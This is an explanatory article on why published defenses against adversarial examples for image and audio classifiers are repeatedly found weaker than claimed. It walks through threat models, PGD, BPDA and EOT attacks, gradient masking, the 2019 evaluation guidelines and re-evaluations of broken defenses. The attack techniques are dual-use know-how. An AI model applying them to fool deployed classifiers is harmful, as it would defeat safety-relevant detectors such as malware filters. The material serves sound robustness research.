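# Why defenses against adversarial attacks keep being wrongly evaluated after the guidelines

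## What a robustness claim asserts and how a test can overstate it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier misclassifies it. Similar attacks work on speech recognisers, malware detectors and language models.

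A defense is a model, or an addition to a model, that its designers claim resists adversarial attacks. They usually publish it with a figure, such as the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Since 2016, other researchers have attacked many of these defenses again and found much lower figures, some close to zero. This continued after *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) set out detailed guidelines for testing a defense.

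### What the figure claims

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only mistake that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

Threat models usually define the attacker's capabilities by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to an input. Under the common ℓ∞ rule, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A typical budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between a pixel value's minimum and maximum. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly. They defend them as precise enough to test, and think a model that fails against tiny changes will almost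 certainly also fail under more realistic conditions. A fair re-test has to stay within the budget, because an attack that exceeds it does not refute the robustness claim, though it may show that the defense is of limited use.

Robustness claims usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the whole defense, including its parameters. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Under the guidelines, a defense may also keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh for each classification qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. A model that withstands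 white-box attacks also withstands attackers who know less, but the converse does not hold.

Given a threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The guidelines express the underlying quantity as a worst-case loss:

average over (x, y) of [ max of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Here x is an input, y its correct class, f the model, D the measure of distance between two inputs, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The maximum is the loss under the most damaging change that the budget allows. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs that an ideal attacker could make the model misclassify, and the true robust accuracy is one minus that share.

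### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Finding the maximum loss by trying every allowed image is infeasible. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to 17 to the power 3,072 candidate images. So a tester runs an attack, which supplies one changed input x′ for each x. The loss at x′ cannot exceed the maximum, so the measured robust accuracy cannot fall below the true robust accuracy on the same inputs. If the attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed it, and the tester counts both cases as successes for the defense.

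Ordinary test accuracy has no such lean. A random sample of inputs may come out too high or too low, and a larger sample helps. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a loss measured with a particular attack is biased below the true worst-case loss, and they call the gap the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A larger sample does nothing to close it. The burden of proof is lopsided as well, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note: one working attack refutes a defense, while its designer has to show that no attack works. (The successful attack is also easy to check. Anyone can measure the change and run the model on the result.)

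A designer can try to avoid the problem by proving robustness instead of testing it. For the common networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, *Reluplex* (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case. Adding a little random noise to the parameters does not make every hard case easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier is efficient on every network even when its running time is averaged over such noise. In practice, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. Organisers of the field's annual competition still describe verification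 as an open problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

A proof, where one is available, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the true value lies between that and the upper bound from attacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give both bounds for a CIFAR-10 network that they trained to be easy to verify. Under perturbations of up to 8/255, it kept 36.69% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and a verifier proved that its accuracy was at least 35.84%, a gap of less than one percentage point. They also tested a network of the same architecture that they had trained for robustness but not for ease of verification. It kept 41.99% accuracy under the same attacks, but the verifier could not prove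 robustness for any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. That leaves little besides the attack figure, which may well be close to the true value but is not guaranteed to be. The verifiable network was less accurate on unaltered images, classifying 53.69% correctly, against 73.55% for the other.

Even a proof covers only the inputs on which somebody ran the verifier, and verifiers have bugs. To test for such bugs, the 2026 competition included a set of small networks called SoundnessBench. Some of its test cases contain planted adversarial examples that standard attacks rarely find, so a verifier that reports one of these cases as robust is wrong.

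### How attacks search, and how a defense can mislead them

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change makes the model's answer worse and how fast. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick. Under the ℓ∞ rule one step is

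xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel value, α is the step size, and Proj clips any value outside the budget back to its edge. The tester usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may restart several times. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one large step.

PGD had decent empirical support. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. In the same paper, they used PGD for adversarial training, a defense that trains a model on adversarial examples generated as it learns. An inner search changes the input to raise the loss,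 and an outer search changes the parameters to lower it. Their CIFAR-10 network kept about 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. The method depends on the attack used in training. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) observes that a model trained against an attack that misses adversarial examples will not resist a stronger one.

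Gradient-based attacks rely on the gradient to lead them toward adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when a defense's gradients misdirect that search even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues call masking that follows from a defense's design "obfuscated gradients" and distinguish three causes. A component may have no usable derivative. The defense may draw random numbers, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. The computation may also be so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes, in which case they rewrite the problem in other variables, in which the gradient does neither.

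They introduced BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) to handle the missing derivative. The attacker runs the defense unchanged to get the output, then replaces the non-differentiable component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the component is a filter that returns nearly the image it received, the approximation can be the identity function, as though the filter were absent. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, and the attack may need more steps. Keeping the real component in the forward computation matters. When the researchers replaced it in both the forward and gradient computations, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another.

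Against randomness the remedy is EOT (expectation over transformation). The attacker runs the defense n times with fresh random numbers, averages the n gradients and follows the average:

∇ E[f(x)] ≈ (1/n) · [∇f₁(x) + … + ∇fₙ(x)]

The attack then works against the defense's average behaviour instead of chasing one random draw.

A gradient-free attack avoids the question by using only the model's outputs. SPSA, which Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack, shifts all pixel values at once in a random pattern, then in the opposite direction, and estimates a slope from the difference between the two outputs. Such attacks use less information than PGD, so they should do worse. If they do better, the gradients are probably masked. Gradient-free attacks can also miss weaknesses, and the 2019 guidelines warn that randomised models defeated those available at the time.

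The attacker has to work out whether a given defense requires BPDA or EOT. An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defense under test. Carlini and colleagues consider existing attacks with default settings inadequate because the inventors of those attacks tuned them on earlier defenses.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, and predicts the class "positive" when the score 3a − 2b is above zero. At (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.5, so the model predicts "positive", which we assume is correct. The attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.2, the budget.

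The attacker wants a low score and can use the negative of the score as his loss. The gradient of this loss is (−3, 2), and PGD follows its signs, lowering a and raising b by 0.1 at each step. It goes to (0.4, 0.6), where the score is 0, and then to (0.3, 0.7), where the score is −0.5, so it finds an adversarial example in two steps. Further steps change nothing, because the projection keeps the point at the edge of the budget.

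A "defense" that rounds the score to one decimal leaves the point (0.3, 0.7) adversarial, still with a score of −0.5. But rounding makes the score piecewise constant, so the gradient at the attacker's starting point, (0.5, 0.5), is exactly zero. PGD without a random start never moves, and the tester records full robustness. The result would be the same with a budget of 10 or 1,000, which should alarm the tester, because every attack should succeed when there is no limit on the change.

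A random start does not restore the gradient, though in this two-dimensional example it lands on an adversarial example by chance about 16% of the time. That becomes much less likely with thousands of input dimensions. For a linear score with equal weights on 3,072 input dimensions, a typical random point inside the budget shifts the score by about one ninety-sixth as much as the worst point.

The adaptive attack is trivial. The attacker computes the output with the rounding and the gradient without it, which is BPDA with the identity function in place of the rounding. As before, the gradient is (−3, 2) and PGD reaches (0.3, 0.7).

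SPSA works too if the nudges are large enough. Moving a up and b down by 0.1 gives a rounded score of 1.0, and the opposite move gives 0.0. Moving both inputs up by 0.1 gives 0.6, and moving both down gives 0.4. Averaging the two slope estimates recovers (3, −2), the true gradient of the score. With nudges of 0.001, every rounded score is 0.5, so SPSA, like PGD, has no slope to follow. A gradient-free attack may therefore also fail just because its settings are wrong.

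### Three ways for a test to go wrong

An attack is too weak when it pursues the right objective but fails to reach it, as in the rounding case. This can also happen when an attack stops too early. Against the model without rounding, seven PGD steps of size 0.01 end at (0.43, 0.57) with a score of 0.15, which is still positive, while eleven steps would have crossed zero. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) sort attack failures by the step of the search at which they occur. They cite two published evaluations that used only seven and ten steps of PGD, and also describe an attack stuck in a flat region of the loss. More steps, restarts or a better gradient can make a weak attack succeed.

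A better optimiser cannot fix an attack that pursues the wrong objective. Suppose the attacker maximises the squared change in the score, because a large change seems likely to alter the classification. The adversarial point (0.3, 0.7) lowers the score by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. The point (0.7, 0.3) raises it by 1, to 1.5, which gives the same loss but moves the model further towards the correct answer. A perfect optimiser may return either point. Tramèr and colleagues found losses with this defect in many defense evaluations and call them inconsistent, because the attack can fail even when the optimiser is guaranteed to find the best value. A related mistake is to attack a copy of the model without the defense's component and hope that the result carries over, since the attacker is then optimising against a different model.

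The remaining possibility is a coding error, where the program does not correctly implement a sound attack. Dropping a minus sign in the example sends PGD to (0.7, 0.3) and yields a perfect robustness figure. Pintor and colleagues found a subtler bug in the four most-used Python libraries for adversarial attacks. Their PGD implementations returned the last point of the search even when it was not adversarial, discarding any adversarial example the search had passed through earlier.

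## The failures of 2016 to 2018 and the guidelines of 2019

### Defensive distillation

In 2016, defensive distillation looked like one of the few defenses that worked. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues designed it for classifiers that end in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores for the classes (its logits) into probabilities. The defender trains one network on ordinary labels, then trains a second network of the same architecture on the first one's probabilities, which may give a handwritten digit an 80% chance of being a 7 and a 20% chance of being a 1. Both networks divide their logits by a constant T during training, and the second one then runs with T = 1. The softer labels were supposed to prevent overfitting and so remove the "blind spots" where adversarial examples might lie.

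Papernot's group tested the defense with JSMA, their own attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. On MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, distillation with T = 100 cut the attack's success rate to 0.45%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defense also withstood the fast gradient sign method, which, like JSMA, was older than the defense.

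That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced JSMA's failure to the scale of the network's logits. JSMA chooses pixels by their effect on the logits and gives every logit equal weight, even for classes the network is very unlikely to predict. Distillation makes this worse, because a network trained at T = 100 learns logits roughly 100 times larger. Switching to probabilities does not help by itself, since the gradients then vanish. When the logits of two classes differ by 5, the less likely class has a probability of 0.7%, but a difference of 500 reduces this to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

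Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient and making two smaller changes. JSMA then caused the chosen misclassification on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner admit this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had modified the attack to suit distilled networks, but it leaves little reason to think distillation helped.

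A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) published a fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They built three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring a change to an image: the number of altered pixels, the largest change to any pixel value, and the straight-line distance between the two images, or ℓ2 distance. All three attacks found adversarial examples for every image tested, on both distilled and ordinary networks. Adversarial examples made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one, provided the undefended network misclassified them with high confidence. This is a transfer attack, and it needs no gradients from the defense.

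### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They first ran their ℓ2 attack on the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had claimed. Then they wrote an attack for each detector, with a loss that rewards fooling the classifier and the detector together, and evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

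One of these defenses gives the classifier an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of attacks by the ignorant attacker. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Another detector uses the network's last hidden layer to estimate how typical an image is of the training data. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original photographs.

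The best of the ten detectors runs the network about 30 times, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off (a technique called dropout), and flags any image on which the outputs vary too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first adaptive attack. That attack failed because its loss depended on probabilities whose values spanned several orders of magnitude, so no single weighting of the loss's terms worked. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss averaged over several fixed copies of the randomised network, which pushes every copy towards the same wrong class and leaves no variation to detect. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed larger changes to the images, about five times larger on CIFAR-10, where people still could not see them. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after a sincere first attempt at an adaptive attack, they would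 have reported that the detector worked.

They closed with five recommendations:

- test with a strong iterative attack
- show that an attacker who knows the defense also fails
- report false positives as well as detections
- use harder data than MNIST
- release the source code

Most of the papers they had examined followed none of these, and they could not get code for seven of the ten detectors, even after asking for it.

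### Two studies of 2018

In February 2018, two teams published similar conclusions. One team, Uesato and colleagues, mainly used their gradient-free attack, SPSA, and chose defenses whose original tests they already suspected. The clearest case was a denoiser that had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know the defense. The original white-box test of the denoiser had created adversarial examples using the classifier alone. When Uesato and colleagues repeated that kind of attack, the defense kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Because the denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, they could then run PGD, an existing attack, through the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

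Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. (They left out two defenses with provable claims and one that claimed only black-box security, meaning security against attackers who cannot see inside the model.) Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, each within the threat model its paper stated.

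| Defense | How it works | Data | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | writes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs by their distance from neighbouring data | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
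| Random resizing and padding | varies the image's size and position | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards one that a generative model rates likelier | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a close match from a generative model | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on examples made for an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

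Defense-GAN is the one defense in the table that was only partly broken. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defense. Three of the papers (on thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend) also proposed adding adversarial training, and the table gives the figures without it. The combined defenses also failed. The published figure for thermometer encoding with adversarial training was 80%, but it fell to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

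Several of the original papers show how the evaluations went wrong. The designers of stochastic activation pruning tested it with a single gradient step computed from a single random draw. For random resizing, the strongest attack in the paper used a small fixed set of patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. The designers dismissed an attack over more patterns as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out with EOT and reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend's designers also ruled out attacking the whole system, because of vanishing gradients and the computation required.

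Both teams tested PixelDefend, random resizing and one of the input transformations, and both found accuracy of 10% or less on each. They used different attacks and some different perturbation budgets, so a quirk of one method is unlikely to explain the results. Neither team broke adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy with PGD and 51% with SPSA on an adversarially trained network.

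Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for cascade adversarial training, but only because the claim was already so low. Its designers had run a strong attack themselves and reported only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 (on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), where ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70%. The papers with weak evaluations had reported higher accuracy.

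Three months after these studies, Carlini (2018) published advice drawn from them, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. He compared testing a defense against existing attacks to fixing a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places by changing the shift to 14. The known attack, which shifts letters back by 13, no longer works, but the cipher is no safer. Carlini added that the defenses in well over half of the roughly 200 defense papers then online already stopped attackers limited to existing algorithms, so another such defense was no advance. He also objected to a common comparison in which a new defense with 90% accuracy against fixed attacks appears to beat an older one with 10% accuracy against adaptive attacks. The page now opens with a notice that says the advice is out of date and directs readers to the 2019 paper.

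### The principles of the guidelines

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* appeared on 18 February 2019 with nine authors from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. Some of them, such as Carlini and Athalye, had broken defenses, and others had built them. Papernot had designed defensive distillation, Ian Goodfellow had worked on thermometer encoding, and Aleksander Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras had worked on adversarial training. Leading researchers had therefore produced some of the failed evaluations, so inexperience is a poor explanation for those failures.

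The introduction to the 2019 guidelines cites seventeen papers to support the claim that most proposed defenses are soon shown to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. The rest of the document consists of principles and a checklist, and Carlini and colleagues expected only the principles to last.

The principles begin with the purpose of the test. A researcher may want to stop a real attacker, measure a system's worst-case behavior, or compare machine perception with human perception. The worst case matters even without an attacker, because random testing rarely finds rare failures. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. Whatever the purpose, the designer has to state a threat model, because without one no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness.

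After months of work on a defense, its designer will readily believe that it works, especially when the standard attacks fail. The next principle from Carlini and colleagues is that the designer should then try as hard as possible to break the defense. They add that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them.

The guidelines therefore demand adaptive attacks, which they call the most important part of any defense paper. The designer should ask why existing attacks might fail against this particular defense, then change them or invent new ones. The guidelines describe an evaluation without this step as "fundamentally flawed". They also reject testing against an attacker who does not know about the defense. The 2017 study of detectors had included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even then, but other researchers cited it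 to justify testing against no stronger attacker. The researchers who conducted the study say they regret not making their purpose explicit.

The last principle is to release the source code and the trained model. A short paper can hardly specify every detail of a defense, and without the code and model, anyone who wants to check the defense has to rebuild it. In the ICLR 2018 study, reimplementing the defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

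### The three tiers of the checklist

The checklist has 25 headings, most with several specific checks. Carlini and colleagues sorted the headings by how often they apply and how much damage an error does.

The nine headings in the top tier, "common severe flaws", cover errors that can invalidate a robustness claim. Under these headings, designers should state a precise threat model, test the complete defense with adaptive attacks, release their code and models, and describe the attacks and their settings in full. They should also report accuracy on unaltered inputs, since a defense that ruins ordinary performance may be useless. If the defense can reject inputs, they should plot how many attacks it catches against how many harmless inputs it rejects. This tier also includes the main sanity tests.

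"Common pitfalls", the middle tier, has nine more headings, which matter greatly for some defenses and not at all for others. If a defense uses random numbers, the attack should average over them. To check the attack itself, the tester can fix the random numbers at one value. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, since randomness did not stop it. If a defense has a non-differentiable component, the attack should use BPDA or a similar technique. Other headings recommend gradient-free attacks, transfer attacks from a model as similar as possible, and several attacks that differ from one another, since running PGD alongside a near-copy of it adds very little. This tier also covers how to cite earlier work. If a defense claimed 99% accuracy and a re-evaluation brought it down to 80%, later papers should report 80%.

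The remaining seven headings are "special-case pitfalls". One recommends using both targeted and untargeted attacks. In theory untargeted attacks are easier, but many of them lower the score of the correct class, while targeted attacks raise the score of another class, and sometimes only the second approach succeeds. Another heading covers attacks that the designer has invented to test a particular defense. It is easy to invent an attack that never works on any model, so the designer should first try it on one that is known to be weak or has been deliberately weakened.

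### The sanity tests

The sanity tests check for results that a properly working attack could not produce. Running them requires no better attack and very little knowledge of the defense. Athalye and colleagues had listed most of these results in 2018 as signs of gradient masking.

The simplest test raises the perturbation budget until the defense has to fail. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1. Then every value v satisfies

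|0.5 − v| ≤ 0.5

so with ε = 0.5 an attacker may set every pixel value to 0.5, which turns any photograph into the same plain grey square. The model has no way of telling which photograph it came from. If it always gives the same answer for grey, that answer is correct for only one class, and on CIFAR-10, with ten classes of equal size, this means 10% of the images. A randomised model may vary its answers, but they cannot depend on the lost photograph, so it still averages 10%. The true robust accuracy at this budget therefore cannot be higher than chance. A measured value of, say, 40% proves that the attack missed adversarial examples, since turning the images grey would have found more.

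At ε = 1 the attacker can replace any image with any other, so an attack should always succeed unless the model gives every image the same answer. The rounding "defense" in the two-input example above fails this test.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until the attack succeeds on every input. The curve can never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. High accuracy can also be suspicious at budgets well below 0.5. Changes of 0.2 already make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable to people, though MNIST digits often stay legible at 0.3. A 2024 defense paper still failed tests of this kind.

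Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks because they can take the same large step first, continue from there and keep the better result. They also recompute the gradient at each step, so they can change direction when the loss curves away from the first estimate. If an iterative attack does worse in practice, it may be stuck at a point where no small change helps, its steps may be too large, or the defense may be masking gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the loss for one input at each step. The loss should improve for the attacker almost every time, and if it does not, a smaller step size may help.

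The rule that gradient-free attacks should do worse than PGD rests on a similar argument. An attacker who has the gradients can always ignore them, so having them cannot make the best available attack weaker. Transfer attacks allow the same comparison, and the results in the thermometer encoding paper included this warning sign. With adversarial training, the model kept 80% accuracy under the paper's white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another model, even though the transfer attack used less knowledge of the defended model.

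Averages can hide cases where one attack succeeds and another fails, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image. Adversarial training passes this stricter test. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

The tester also has to check that the attack ran for long enough, so that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but the guidelines cite a case that needed a million. The tester should not solve this by limiting the attacker to fewer steps, since hardly any realistic attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. The tester can also try thousands of random changes within the budget. If these turn up an adversarial example that the main attack missed, the main attack needs to be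 improved.

Failing any of these tests shows that the measured accuracy is too high, or at least that the attack needs repair, but it does not show what the true accuracy is. A defense that passes them all may still fall to an attack that nobody has tried.

### Counting image by image

Testers usually run several attacks, and how they combine the results changes the measured robustness. For example, if a model correctly classifies ten unaltered images, attack A might make it misclassify altered versions of images 1 to 5, and attack B altered versions of images 4 to 8.

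| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right |
| Attack B | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Either attack | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right |

Each attack alone leaves five of the ten images correctly classified, so a paper that reports only its most damaging attack gives the defense a robust accuracy of 50%. But an attacker with both can use A on images 1 to 3, B on images 6 to 8, and whichever works on images 4 and 5. Only images 9 and 10 withstand both attacks, so the robust accuracy is at most 20%.

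Write c(a(x)) = 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. The guidelines ask for

average over x of [ min over a of c(a(x)) ]

and not for

min over a of [ average over x of c(a(x)) ]

The per-example figure is never the higher of the two. It is also closer to the definition of robust accuracy, which lets the attacker choose the most damaging change for each input separately. It provides a single basis for comparing defenses when one does better against attack A and another against attack B.

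The gap in this example is larger than usual. Carlini and colleagues observe that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-example result, and they placed the rule in the lowest tier. With a randomised defense, the tester must also avoid counting lucky draws as successes. For two such defenses, Athalye and colleagues repeated the classification ten times and counted an attack only when all ten answers were wrong. Accuracy still fell to 0% for one defense and below 10% for the other, so luck does not explain those breaks.

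### What the checklist could not do

Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their list as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They thought it likely that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every item, and they knew that some of the strongest defenses, including adversarial training, did not. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations they knew of. They thought that following the list without thinking about the particular defense would probably do harm, so they made a warning against following it mindlessly the first heading in the top tier. That advice is sound, but it makes the list hard for a reviewer to enforce.

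"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", which set out the 2019 guidelines, recommends that other researchers re-evaluate defenses even if every designer runs every recommended test. By its estimate, only one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. By 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues, adaptive attacks had become the "de facto standard" for evaluating defenses, yet better adaptive attacks broke thirteen more published defenses.

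Carlini and colleagues also expected the common mistakes to change, and called the paper a "living document" that they would revise periodically. Its public repository, *adv eval paper* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), repeats the promise and warns that most of the specific advice "may quickly become out of date". As of June 2025, the repository's changelog recorded no change to the advice. Its only two entries were for the first version, on 18 February 2019, and for a note on author order two days later. (Both entries give the year as 2018, evidently by mistake.) Somebody may have made small edits without logging them. The attacks that the checklist recommends as starting points all date from 2018 or earlier.

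## Thirteen defenses re-evaluated in 2020

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recently published defenses and circumvented all of them. Three of the four researchers (Carlini, Brendel and Mądry) had helped write the 2019 guidelines. Most of the defenses' designers had tried at least one adaptive attack, unlike most of those whose defenses had been re-evaluated earlier.

To qualify, a defense had to have been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, so independent reviewers had already judged it sound. It also had to illustrate some idea clearly. If two defenses used the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, the researchers chose one. They reported on every defense they initially selected, so they did not drop any that held up. All thirteen failed, but this doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field because the sample was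 not random. The researchers did expect one of the defenses, asymmetrical adversarial training, to resist their attacks because its designers "seemed to have done everything right", so they were not picking only easy targets.

Tramèr and colleagues tested each defense under its own threat model. All thirteen teams had claimed white-box robustness and either published their code or supplied it on request. (In 2017, Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors they evaluated.) Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team and offered to share their attack code or the adversarial examples. Twelve teams confirmed the results, and the thirteenth did not reply.

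### Claimed and measured figures

Unless the table says otherwise, percentages are accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Defense | How it works | Original figure | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All (ICLR 2020) | keeps only the largest values in each layer | 13.1%; 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd (ICML 2019) | flags images whose class scores shift under noise | detects 71.4% of adaptive attacks | detects 0% |
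| Generative classifiers (ICML 2019) | scores how well each class accounts for the image | above 0% even at 25/255 | 1% |
| Robust sparse Fourier transform (NeurIPS 2018) | compresses the image before classifying it | over 75% with 55 pixels changed (MNIST) | median attack changes 14.8 pixels, against 15 with no defense |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy (ICLR 2020) | trains the network with a different loss | 24% under a standard attack | under 0.5% |
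| Error-correcting codes (NeurIPS 2019) | combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (ICML 2019) | trains several models to differ from one another | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR (ICLR 2020) | takes a vote of models with different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency (ICLR 2019) | compares transcripts of part of a recording and the whole | attacks often failed even with no limit on the change | attacks always succeed; median change 46, against 41 with no defense |
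| Mixup inference (ICLR 2020) | averages over blends with other images | about 57% with adversarial training | 43.9%, against 42.5% for the same adversarially trained network without the blending |
| ME-Net (ICML 2019) | deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 40.8%; 51.9% with adversarial training | 13%; 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (ICLR 2020) | trains one detector for each class | 30%; 55% in a second version | 11%; 37% |
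| Turning a weakness into a strength (NeurIPS 2019) | tests an image's response to noise and to an attack | attacks succeed 8.5% or 32% of the time at 0.1, depending on the loss | 0% accuracy, 0% detected |

The 24% for the softmax defense is the accuracy Tramèr and colleagues started from, and may not be the main result its designers reported. The changes in the audio row are on a scale of 65,536 possible values.

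Most of these defenses did no better than a comparable model without the defense, though some kept part of their robustness, and the researchers did not claim that the underlying ideas were worthless. When combined with adversarial training, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net were less robust than ordinary adversarial training alone, as was the second version of asymmetrical adversarial training. Mixup inference raised the accuracy of its adversarially trained network by only 1.4 percentage points.

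### How far adaptive testing had spread

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and "nearly all of them" by 2020. The increase is believable, but the numbers are rough. The 2017 figure comes from the study of ten detectors, the 2018 figure comes from the study of defenses at ICLR 2018, and the 2020 figure seems to rest largely on the thirteen defenses in the new study. These groups are small, and different people chose them for different reasons.

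"Nearly all" also seems like an overstatement. According to the researchers, the papers on the Fourier transform, the softmax loss and error-correcting codes contained no adaptive test. The EMPIR paper contained no explicit one, though its code approximated gradients much as BPDA does. So at most ten of the thirteen papers contained an adaptive test, or nine if EMPIR is excluded. The k-Winners-Take-All paper also based its main results on existing attacks, without redesigning them for the defense.

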